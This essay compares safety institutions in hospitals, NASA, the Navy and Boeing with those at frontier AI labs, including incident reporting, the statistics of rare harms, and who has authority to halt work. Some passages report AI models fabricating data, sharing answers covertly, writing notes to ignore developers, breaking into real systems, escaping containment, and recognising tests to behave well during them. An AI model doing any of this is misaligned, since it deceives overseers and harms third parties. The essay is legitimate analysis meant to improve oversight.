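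A unit can learn from its own figures if it counts the same way every month, because a consistent error affects the level more than the trend. Comparisons between units need more, including a shared definition, similar testing, and ideally an outside check on a sample of cases.

### Rare disasters and clean records

Even perfect counting has a limit when the harm is rare. Suppose each release of a new AI model has the same probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and the releases are independent. The chance of $n$ releases without a catastrophe is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

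$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. By the same rule, if a switch at a fuel depot has no failures in about 300 tests, the results support a failure rate of no more than one in 100.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Exact 95% upper bound on $p$ | $3/n$ |
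|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After ten releases without a catastrophe, a lab can exclude only probabilities above about 26% per release, which is too weak a bound to show that releases are safe. A lab that released ten models a year would need 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to one in 1,000. Early releases also provide little evidence about the next one, because each model can do more than the last.

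There may be excellent engineering reasons to think the risk is far lower than 26%, but the clean record provides very little evidence of that.

Near misses provide more data. A lab's containment failures might drop from 40 one year to 20 the next. A drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The lab can use this result if it searched for failures equally hard in both years and its small failures share some causes with the large one it fears. The second condition may not hold. On building sites, for example, the rate of minor injuries turned out to be a poor guide to the rate of serious ones.

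### What AI labs can see

AI labs get some results almost at once. When testers find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, engineers can change the safeguards and retry the prompt to see whether it still works. They learn less from this about the many other prompts an attacker might write.

Labs can also monitor their models in use. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six cases of misbehaviour that the company published in September. In one case, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and then fabricated earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. In another, models in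 supposedly separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board to exchange answers. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes.

People can recognise this behaviour as wrong without a theory of what the model wants, but they have to look for it, and finding it can take a long time. The earliest of the six cases was from October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, describes all six as observed by the company in the previous six months. If both dates are right, the October case went unnoticed for more than four months.

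Anthropic had a similar experience with more serious incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests of hacking ability. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Two of them did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models got in through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm.

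The first search had missed a set of records, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. In them it found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those and found no other cases as serious. This search was far more thorough than the first, although a Claude model checking other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

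So Anthropic could have seen the first break-in when it happened, but took about seven months to find it. Better monitoring can shorten such delays, but it can't reveal every result. If a user asks for help with a dangerous experiment, the lab has a record of the conversation but usually can't find out what the user did next. A lab also can't observe the attacks its safeguards deterred.

### Incident reports from AI labs

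California's law on frontier AI now requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use. Under the statute's text on Counsel Stack, an incident report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

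Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more from the companies that sign it. They must report a serious incident to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents, which include the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. The European form is closer to aviation's method because a company can't complete it without investigating. California's minimum could produce a collection of brief notices unless officials follow them up.

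Very little from these official channels has reached the public. California lets only staff who need to know see reports on internal use, and there appears to be no published count of the incidents developers have reported since the duty began in 2026. Confidentiality may well encourage franker reports, as it does in aviation, but for now outsiders can't see whether the system works. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and lists how to sort that information among the early choices that will matter for years.

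On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California proposed expanding incident reporting, citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement doesn't list the incidents, so outsiders can't compare the number with what labs have disclosed.

Much of what the public knows about near misses comes from voluntary disclosure. Under OpenAI's framework, staff sort suspected cases by how much investigation each needs. The company aims to publish the clearest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones take longer. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was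 acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

Without such standards, labs are in much the same position as the intensive care units. All four of Anthropic's published incidents are break-ins at other organisations. OpenAI's six include invented data and concealed mistakes, which another lab might log as ordinary errors. Readers therefore can't tell from the counts which company's models behave better, and a lab that searches harder or defines an incident more broadly will look worse. The legal channels don't remove this problem, because the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies.

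Still, the disclosures of July 2026 worked as incident reports should. After another company's accident, Anthropic looked for the same fault in its own tests and found it. It told the organisations affected and suspended all tests of hacking ability that might reach the public internet. Probably few of the English health service's millions of reports have had such a direct effect. But it took a famous accident to prompt the search, and the fourth case came to light only because Anthropic was preparing records for an outsider. OpenAI has since also begun to admit outside assessors, who will examine its monitoring systems in a pilot described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

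### Models that recognise tests

Labs release few models but can run many more tests. The results are informative only if the model behaves in a test as it would in real use. OpenAI already treats this as a matter of degree. At the lowest of its three tiers for loss of control, a model can understand, when prompted, that it is being evaluated, and may subtly underperform when instructed to.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of real tasks, recognises a fraction $r$ of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The lab will measure a failure rate of only $(1-r)p$. If the model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%. The rule of three weakens in the same proportion, because only the tests that the model failed to recognise count as trials:

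$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

Ten thousand tests without a failure would normally put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03%. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, the bound rises to 0.3%, and if it recognised all of them, the tests establish nothing about real use. A lab also has to estimate $r$, which is difficult if the model has any reason to hide that it recognises tests.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic had told the models in its four incidents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet. The models may have attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. The incidents are clear evidence that the containment failed, but weaker evidence about what the models would do if they knew their targets were real.

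Monitoring a model in ordinary use avoids some of this uncertainty, because the tasks are real and the model is less likely to treat them as tests. It works only while the monitors can detect what the model does. A model in the second of OpenAI's three tiers could find and exploit gaps in the monitoring if it had an incentive to.

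## Professional ownership: infection control in Michigan and England

Professional ownership means that the people who do a job regard a practice as their own standard and correct colleagues who skip it. Without it, staff can know that a practice works and still say nothing when a colleague doesn't follow it. In *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013), a junior doctor in English intensive care described putting in central lines wearing gloves but no other protective clothing, because one senior doctor did it that way and made the day miserable for juniors who wanted to do it properly.

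More training would not have helped, since the doctor already knew the right technique. Enthusiasm is not enough either, because a keen nurse may follow every step yet say nothing about a surgeon's lapse. Ownership is also narrower than a safety culture, which covers attitudes across a whole organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes such a culture as a frame that lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one, and warns engineers not to treat it as something they can install, like an operating system. Ownership applies to a particular practice and can extend across employers, as when anaesthetists at competing hospitals hold one another to the same monitoring rules.

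A university and the state hospital association ran a programme in Michigan to prevent central-line infections, and a government agency copied it in England. The two programmes come close to a natural experiment on ownership, in which circumstances rather than researchers give similar groups different treatment.

### Michigan's Keystone programme

Starting in 2004, 103 intensive care units in Michigan adopted five practices for central lines. Staff washed their hands, cleaned the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, used full sterile coverings, preferred a vein under the collarbone, and removed lines that a patient no longer needed. Within 18 months the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days, where a catheter day is one patient having one line for one day. At those rates, a unit that always had ten lines in use would have gone from an infection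 about every 13 days to one about every 71 days.

Keystone had no comparison group, but later studies suggest that the effect was real. Deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the underlying trend.

Popular accounts gave the credit to a simple checklist. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, thought this was a myth, and that hospitals that believed it would copy the form of the programme without whatever made it work. They proposed six mechanisms:

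1. **Pressure to join.** Forty units signed up at first. Others followed as word spread, until staying out looked bad and the programme covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds.
2. **A community across hospitals.** Staff joined regular conference calls and met every six months at residential workshops of up to 500 people. Participants gradually took over most of the agenda, and the organisers added a cocktail hour.
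3. **A new view of the problem.** Many doctors and nurses had thought of these infections as an unavoidable part of intensive care. The leaders told them about Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed that some units had far fewer infections than others.
4. **Changes to the work and to who could correct whom.** Each unit kept the equipment for inserting a line on one cart. A nurse watched every insertion with a checklist and had the authority to stop the doctor.
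5. **Infection figures as discipline.** Each unit received its own rate regularly, alongside anonymous figures for the others. Many put theirs up on the wall.
6. **Hard edges.** This was the authors' term for a limited use of threats. If a unit failed to send its data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that failed they asked the unit to leave. None left.

The fourth mechanism is the closest to professional ownership, and it depended on the sixth. Nurses feared that doctors would respond angrily if challenged, so the programme's leaders invited nurses to telephone them if a doctor insisted on carrying on. No nurse called, but several reported that threatening to call had worked very well. Some doctors called to complain that the programme was stirring up revolution among nurses.

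Units could design their own checklists as long as they kept the five practices. Aveling, Martin and colleagues (2017) argue in *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* that this freedom let local staff feel the work was theirs without weakening the standard. They also think the threats and the community made each other more effective, because a demand for data carries more weight when colleagues elsewhere have already sent theirs.

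Five people, two of whom had led the programme, proposed these six explanations after the fact. Nobody had studied the units' daily work while the programme ran. The explanations fit what happened, but the Michigan case alone can't show which of them mattered.

### England's copy

Matching Michigan ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 units. Its clinical content was close to the original, but its organisers delivered it quite differently.

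| | Keystone | Matching Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency, with a senior doctor and nurse on the team |
| Entry | One group | Four groups, in turn |
| Opening weeks | Six weeks of coaching calls | Training in data collection |
| Meetings | Residential, every six months | Two training events per group, of a day or less |
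| Contact between units | Continuous calls, with 100 to 200 people | Calls abandoned after poor attendance |
| The clinical practices | New to the units as a checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
| Who counted infections | Infection control staff from outside the unit, at the leaders' request | Whoever the unit chose |

By the end, adult units in England averaged 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter days, almost exactly Michigan's figure and 60% below the 3.7 the first group reported at the start. The agency could have used a simple before-and-after comparison to claim a major success.

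The staggered entry allowed a better test. If the programme was causing the fall, units should have stayed near 3.7 until they joined. Instead, each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached in the programme. The programme did not target infections that patients had picked up outside intensive care, but these fell just as fast. The estimated effect $E$ in the difference-in-differences formula is therefore close to zero.

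That conclusion may understate the programme's effect. The waiting units could read the programme's materials online and knew their turn was coming, so some may have started early, which would have narrowed the measured difference between the two groups.

### What researchers saw in the units

While the programme was running, Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 19 units, including two that had not joined. They observed for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 doctors and nurses. They sorted the 17 participating units by how far staff credited the programme for the way they worked. It had transformed one unit, boosted existing efforts in five and changed little in the other 11.

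Staff in the transformed unit had tried to reduce infections before and failed. When they began counting, they found a high rate that nobody had suspected. A young consultant (a senior hospital doctor) built a team of doctors and nurses and chose a senior nurse to watch insertions and interrupt if anything was wrong. The consultants had nurses watch them too, so that juniors could see the rules applied to everyone. The unit's reported infections fell to zero. Staff said this was the first such effort to come from the unit itself.

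In the boosted units, local leaders had already made progress and used the programme to get money or to overrule reluctant colleagues. One senior nurse called the programme "merely a hook" for what the staff wanted to do anyway.

Elsewhere people were mostly puzzled or irritated. One consultant thought the only new requirement was to wear a hat. Somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". A nurse said that where hospital executives were interested only in getting the numbers, staff went "back to just tick boxing". Only eight of the 17 units realised the checklist was meant to be used during an insertion, and only two consistently used it that way.

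The training did little to change this. The programme's evaluators found that units attending both training days submitted more complete data than the rest but did not have lower infection rates.

So far this supports the case for ownership, but hygiene during insertions was mostly very good across the 19 units, even in the two that had never joined the programme. The researchers had sorted units by how much change staff credited to the programme, so "little change" could describe a unit with excellent care. Whoever defaced that file may well have felt ownership of the hygiene practice while feeling none for the programme.

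### Had government already done the work?

A competing explanation is that English hospitals had made most of the improvement before the programme began, because of government pressure. From 2001, hospitals had to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. Inspectors gained new powers over infection control in 2006, and from 2009 some hospitals could lose income if they couldn't show compliance. Staff widely considered these policies harsh.

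If English units had once been as bad as Michigan's, at 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, then 4.0 of the total fall of 6.2, nearly two-thirds, came before Matching Michigan started. But nobody knows the earlier English rate, because there was no national count, and the two countries may have counted infections differently. Doctors were also reaching a consensus about these infections over the same years, partly because of Keystone's success. Government pressure probably caused much of the fall, but the evidence can't separate its effect from that of the consensus.

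If this reading is even partly right, professional ownership is not strictly necessary. Outside pressure can get people to adopt a practice, and they may later come to see it as normal. Ownership seems to have mattered most where pressure had failed, as in the transformed unit, and where a senior person could have ignored the rule without anyone outside finding out.

Ownership can also achieve little when each team owns a different project. Aveling and colleagues compare Keystone with a British lung cancer programme that let each of 30 hospital teams choose its own problem and solution. The teams felt the work was theirs, but they had no common standard to hold one another to, and only 18 returned data on their projects. On most national measures they improved no more than a randomly chosen control group, although the share of patients receiving active treatment rose by 5.2%, compared with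 1.2% in the control group. Lung cancer care involves many departments, and it had no proven set of steps like Michigan's five.

AI labs have hazards of both kinds. Isolating a test environment is like caring for a central line, because engineers can agree on the steps and see when a colleague skips one. Making sure a model has no harmful goals is more like improving lung cancer care, and researchers would have to agree on a practice before they could take ownership of it.

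### Whether AI safety is a profession

AI safety has few of the institutions of a profession. Nobody needs a licence or a required course of study to train a frontier model or to judge whether one is safe, and no professional body can strike off a researcher who signs a misleading report. Computing societies publish codes of ethics, but membership is voluntary. Each lab still writes its own safety framework, although some have begun to support an industry standards body.

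Licensing may matter less than it seems. Doctors and nurses in Michigan were licensed both before and after Keystone, and the English consultant who made juniors work with no protective clothing but gloves was licensed too. A profession probably helps more by giving its members a standing that doesn't depend on their employer. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation gave anaesthetists something like this through grants and a newsletter that no single hospital controlled.

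Some people at the labs do care about the risk and say so publicly. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Important colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Lab staff also publish research on how their own models deceive and escape. Anaesthesia's leaders began similarly, by admitting that their field was less safe than it should be.

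David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2023 that such attitudes determine whether other safety measures work. In his view, audits and standards can help people who care, but where people don't, most measures turn into box-ticking and companies evade regulation or make it useless. He doubted that AI companies would develop a safety culture easily, partly because people in the field disagree about what the risks are. The worst harms are also rare, lie in the future and fall mostly on others, so people see no reminder of them in their daily work. And many researchers come from universities or start-ups, where few people are used to thinking about the dangers of their work.

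Manheim's argument fits the English units whose executives wanted only numbers well, but it fits the wider English record less well, since coercion seems to have improved hygiene among people who resented it. The Michigan case also suggests that a procedure can help create the culture it needs. Nurses there began correcting doctors because the checklist made it their job. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI, similarly says that the method could help build a safety culture, but that a company has to value safety before it will pay for the method.

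Caring about safety is also not enough if the people who care have little say over the work. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from a safety team they thought was not "technical enough". A consultant said that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer recruits. These interviews covered AI engineering in general and are old by the field's standards, but any lab that leaves safety to a separate team risks the same division. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 partly address this by making the leader of a training run answer for its safety case.

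David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon after those guidelines came out. Robinson blamed the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices. This is one insider's judgement, but Robinson saw how the company produced its safety documents.

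Robinson also wrote that three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's "longest-tenured employees", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Short tenures would make it hard to pass on professional norms, whatever their cause, but they are weak evidence that people are leaving. If a company doubled its staff every year and nobody ever left, only about 9% would have been there for three and a half years or more ($2^{-3.5} \approx 0.09$). Safety researchers have left, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). But a list of resignations doesn't give a rate, and labs don't appear to publish how many safety staff they have or lose.

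### Protection for people who object

People need some protection to correct a colleague, as the Michigan nurses' telephone number showed. Around 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, they denied mishandling anything and said the affair had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives both accounts.

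Outsiders can't tell who is right. A lab does have secrets worth protecting, including some that people could use to cause harm. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who are unsure what they may discuss with outside researchers will probably discuss less. California's law on frontier AI protects staff who manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a responsible manager, but not if they tell an outside research group.

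OpenAI requires a dissent report on each safety case, so at least one person has the job of objecting. A nurse had much the same job in the transformed English unit, and it worked because the consultants let nurses correct them in front of their juniors. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of daily work in a frontier lab, so it isn't known how often senior researchers there accept corrections from junior ones.

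## Authority to stop work under commercial pressure

The Michigan nurses could stop a doctor in the middle of a procedure because the programme's leaders, who did not work for that doctor, had promised to back them. Such authority to stop work has three parts. Somebody responsible for safety can halt a job. Whoever runs the schedule is not that person's boss and doesn't control their pay, budget or next post. And the person responsible for safety has stopped work when doing so was expensive, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the first two parts are real.

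Two arrangements resemble the authority to stop work but are weaker. An advisory committee can recommend a halt, but somebody else decides. An organisation that promises to pause says when it will stop, but not who can make it stop if its leaders want to continue. METR found promises of this kind in the labs' policies, alongside provisions for changing the policies later. Committees and promises are both useful, but they are weakest under production pressure, when schedule, cost and competition work against safety.

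### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints.

People usually attribute the decision to launch Challenger to schedule pressure. *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, describes how engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended delaying the launch, and how NASA's managers pushed back until Thiokol's managers gave way. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

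In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people had followed the rules, though she had expected to find managers breaking them to keep to the schedule. O-rings first came back damaged from the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the joint still had a safety margin and classed the risk as acceptable. They did the same when later flights showed worse damage, so the range they accepted kept widening. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's own engineers had supported those earlier decisions to fly.

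On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places joined a conference call. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. They had little data, and gas had leaked past a seal on that coldest flight but also on one at 75°F. NASA's reviews relied on quantitative evidence, and by that standard the engineers had a weak case. Larry Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, attacked it. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

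Thiokol therefore had a veto, but it gave it up about half an hour later. The company left the call to confer, and four executives took over the discussion. One of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. When Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended a launch, none of its engineers spoke up, and several people on the other end assumed that the engineers had changed their minds.

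Lund had the power to stop the launch, but he reported to the executive who told him to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and their company wanted to keep NASA's business. NASA's own safety staff did not provide a check either. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had thought to invite them to the call, and that safety staff at two NASA centres worked under the managers whose work they checked.

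If Vaughan is right, though, independence alone might not have saved the crew. An independent engineer on the call would have seen the same thin data and probably judged them by the same standards. A different burden of proof could have changed the outcome. That night the engineers had to show that the cold joint was unsafe, when the people who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation required proof of safety for disputed medical practices, and the US Navy requires it for submarines.

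### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 during a deep dive, with 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. The shipyard had tested 145 of the boat's pipe joints and found about 14% of them below standard, but the boat went to sea with most of its roughly 3,000 joints untested.

By the end of that year the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a certification programme for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and bring a flooding boat back to the surface. It covers nothing else. Three groups share the decisions:

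- Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule.
- A technical authority sets the requirements and decides which departures from them are acceptable.
- A safety and quality office checks that the finished work meets the requirements.

Suppose a yard finds a valve with no inspection record two weeks before a submarine is due to sail. SUBSAFE requires "objective quality evidence", roughly a fact about the part that somebody else can verify, so a valve without a record counts as uninspected. The programme manager wants to sail on time but can't waive the requirement. The manager can consider the schedule only when choosing among options that the technical authority has already accepted, such as inspecting the valve again, replacing it, or sailing with a depth limit.

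Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now. It has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. *Reflections on safety* blames schedule pressure for the delay in certifying the boat and attributes the loss to the missing certificate. The second claim is too strong, because nobody has established why Scorpion sank, and Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

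Some of the improvement reflects a long-term trend, since many of the 16 were primitive boats from the Navy's early decades. The change is still much larger than anything hospitals saw from the surgical checklist, and lost submarines are easy to count. But the record doesn't show how much independent authority contributed, because better welding and inspection were introduced at the same time.

### NASA's copy

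NASA was already studying SUBSAFE when it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without disaster. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get military photographs of the wing, but managers cancelled the request.

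The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the reforms after Challenger had left NASA's safety staff dependent on the programmes they oversaw, including for funding. It cited the Navy's submarine programmes as a model and urged NASA to create an independent technical authority. This authority would control the technical requirements and all waivers to them, be funded by headquarters, and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

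NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003, which runs its own tests and analyses when somebody raises a technical worry. Its findings can embarrass a programme manager, but it can't stop the manager from going ahead. NASA came closer to what the board had asked for when it made its chief engineer the technical authority. The chief engineer then appointed "warrant holders" for particular systems, as the Navy does. By 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres.

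The June 2006 review before the second shuttle flight after Columbia tested this authority. Foam on one part of the fuel tank was still a hazard, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go". NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later because the shuttles had to retire in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the danger was more to the vehicle than to the crew and did not take the matter further. The shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

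The transfer partly worked. In 1986 the engineers' objections never reached the officials who gave the final approval, but in 2006 senior staff objected in writing, and the public heard about it. However, NASA had copied the Navy's job titles without its rule that the person responsible for the schedule can't add to the list of acceptable options, so Griffin, who was responsible for the flight schedule, could also decide that the risk was acceptable.

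NASA flew 22 missions after Columbia and lost none. That says little about the new system. If every flight had still carried the programme's average risk of 2 in 135, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

$$(1 - 2/135)^{22} \approx 0.72.$$

### Stopping while rivals carry on

Boeing, unlike NASA and the Navy, was selling a product. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem on the 737 MAX 8. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem already worked well on a military tanker, but pilots didn't learn of the important differences between the two versions until after the 737 MAX 8 had begun to crash.

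AI labs are under at least as much pressure. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about catastrophe, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Unlike the Navy, a lab that stops work also has to consider whether stopping helps anyone if a competitor trains the same kind of model a month later.

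Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training if a model became dangerous before the required safeguards were ready. Axios reports that Anthropic "dialed back that language in February" 2026. Version 3 of the policy separates the safeguards Anthropic will put in place whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and the most demanding ones are in the second group. Anthropic still commits to delaying development, but only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promises more disclosure, including a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review of some reports.

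Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that one company probably couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Its main argument was that if careful developers stopped while careless rivals continued, the rivals would set the pace and the careful developers would lose their chance to do safety research on the best models.

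I would be easy to treat this as a simple retreat, but the argument has some force.

It stops one company from giving up its position for no benefit. But the commitment now depends on Anthropic's own judgement of where it stands in a race, which outsiders can't check and which a company under pressure has reasons to misjudge.

The decision also rests with people who run the research. Under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions. In 2024 the company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. The Navy would not let one person hold both jobs, however seriously they took the duty.

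Other labs' frameworks also have clauses that depend on what rivals do. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't rise. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind presents its recommended security levels as advice to the whole field, because one company's precautions achieve less if others don't take them.

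These clauses get easier to satisfy as more labs weaken their safeguards. Suppose five labs each pose a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe with strong safeguards and 1% with weak ones. Risks this small can simply be added, so the total starts at 1%. Each lab that weakens its safeguards adds 0.8 percentage points, which looks modest to that lab, but the total climbs to 1.8%, 2.6%, 3.4%, 4.2% and finally 5%, five times the original risk. The second lab to weaken its safeguards raises the total by 44%, while the fifth raises it by only 19% and can argue more plausibly that its decision hardly matters.

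OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment publicly is a partial remedy, since a lab will think harder about an adjustment it has to announce. But nobody outside the company has to agree that the conditions for making one have been met.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI disclosed at least five halts between July and October 2026. The table leaves out OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold in mid-August.

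| When | What stopped | Why | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks | New kinds of failure in internal use | Limited access, after new tests and monitoring |
| July | Frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in at another company | One workload at a time, under stricter controls |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | As each workload met the new standard |
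| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in and the Astra results | After hardening and wider monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | A research model reached the internet | After validated fixes and attempts to break them |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and the third from its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The terms of the September pause are in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

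These halts cost money and delay research. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. The monitoring it expanded at the same time uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, and that expense continues after a pause ends. TechSpot reported that in September the company also abandoned the model that had reached the internet and planned to train a new one from scratch.

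It is much harder to find out who decided on the August pause, because OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account and names nobody who asked for the pause or ordered it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leaders decide, so the group's formal role is advisory. That role may matter less than the role of the staff on call. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a 30-minute rule for alerts, under which the safety, security and research teams are to pause a run themselves. This rule is OpenAI's closest equivalent to the cord that workers pull to stop a car assembly line.

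The first known stop, on 20 September, was delayed by two and a half hours after the automatic shutdown failed and somebody had to stop the run by hand. OpenAI then cut off internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). It also built its central shutdown system, Control Room, so that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. OpenAI says the system is meant to keep working when other systems fail. These changes make a stop faster once somebody has decided on it, but they don't change who can make that decision.

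### Two readings of the pauses

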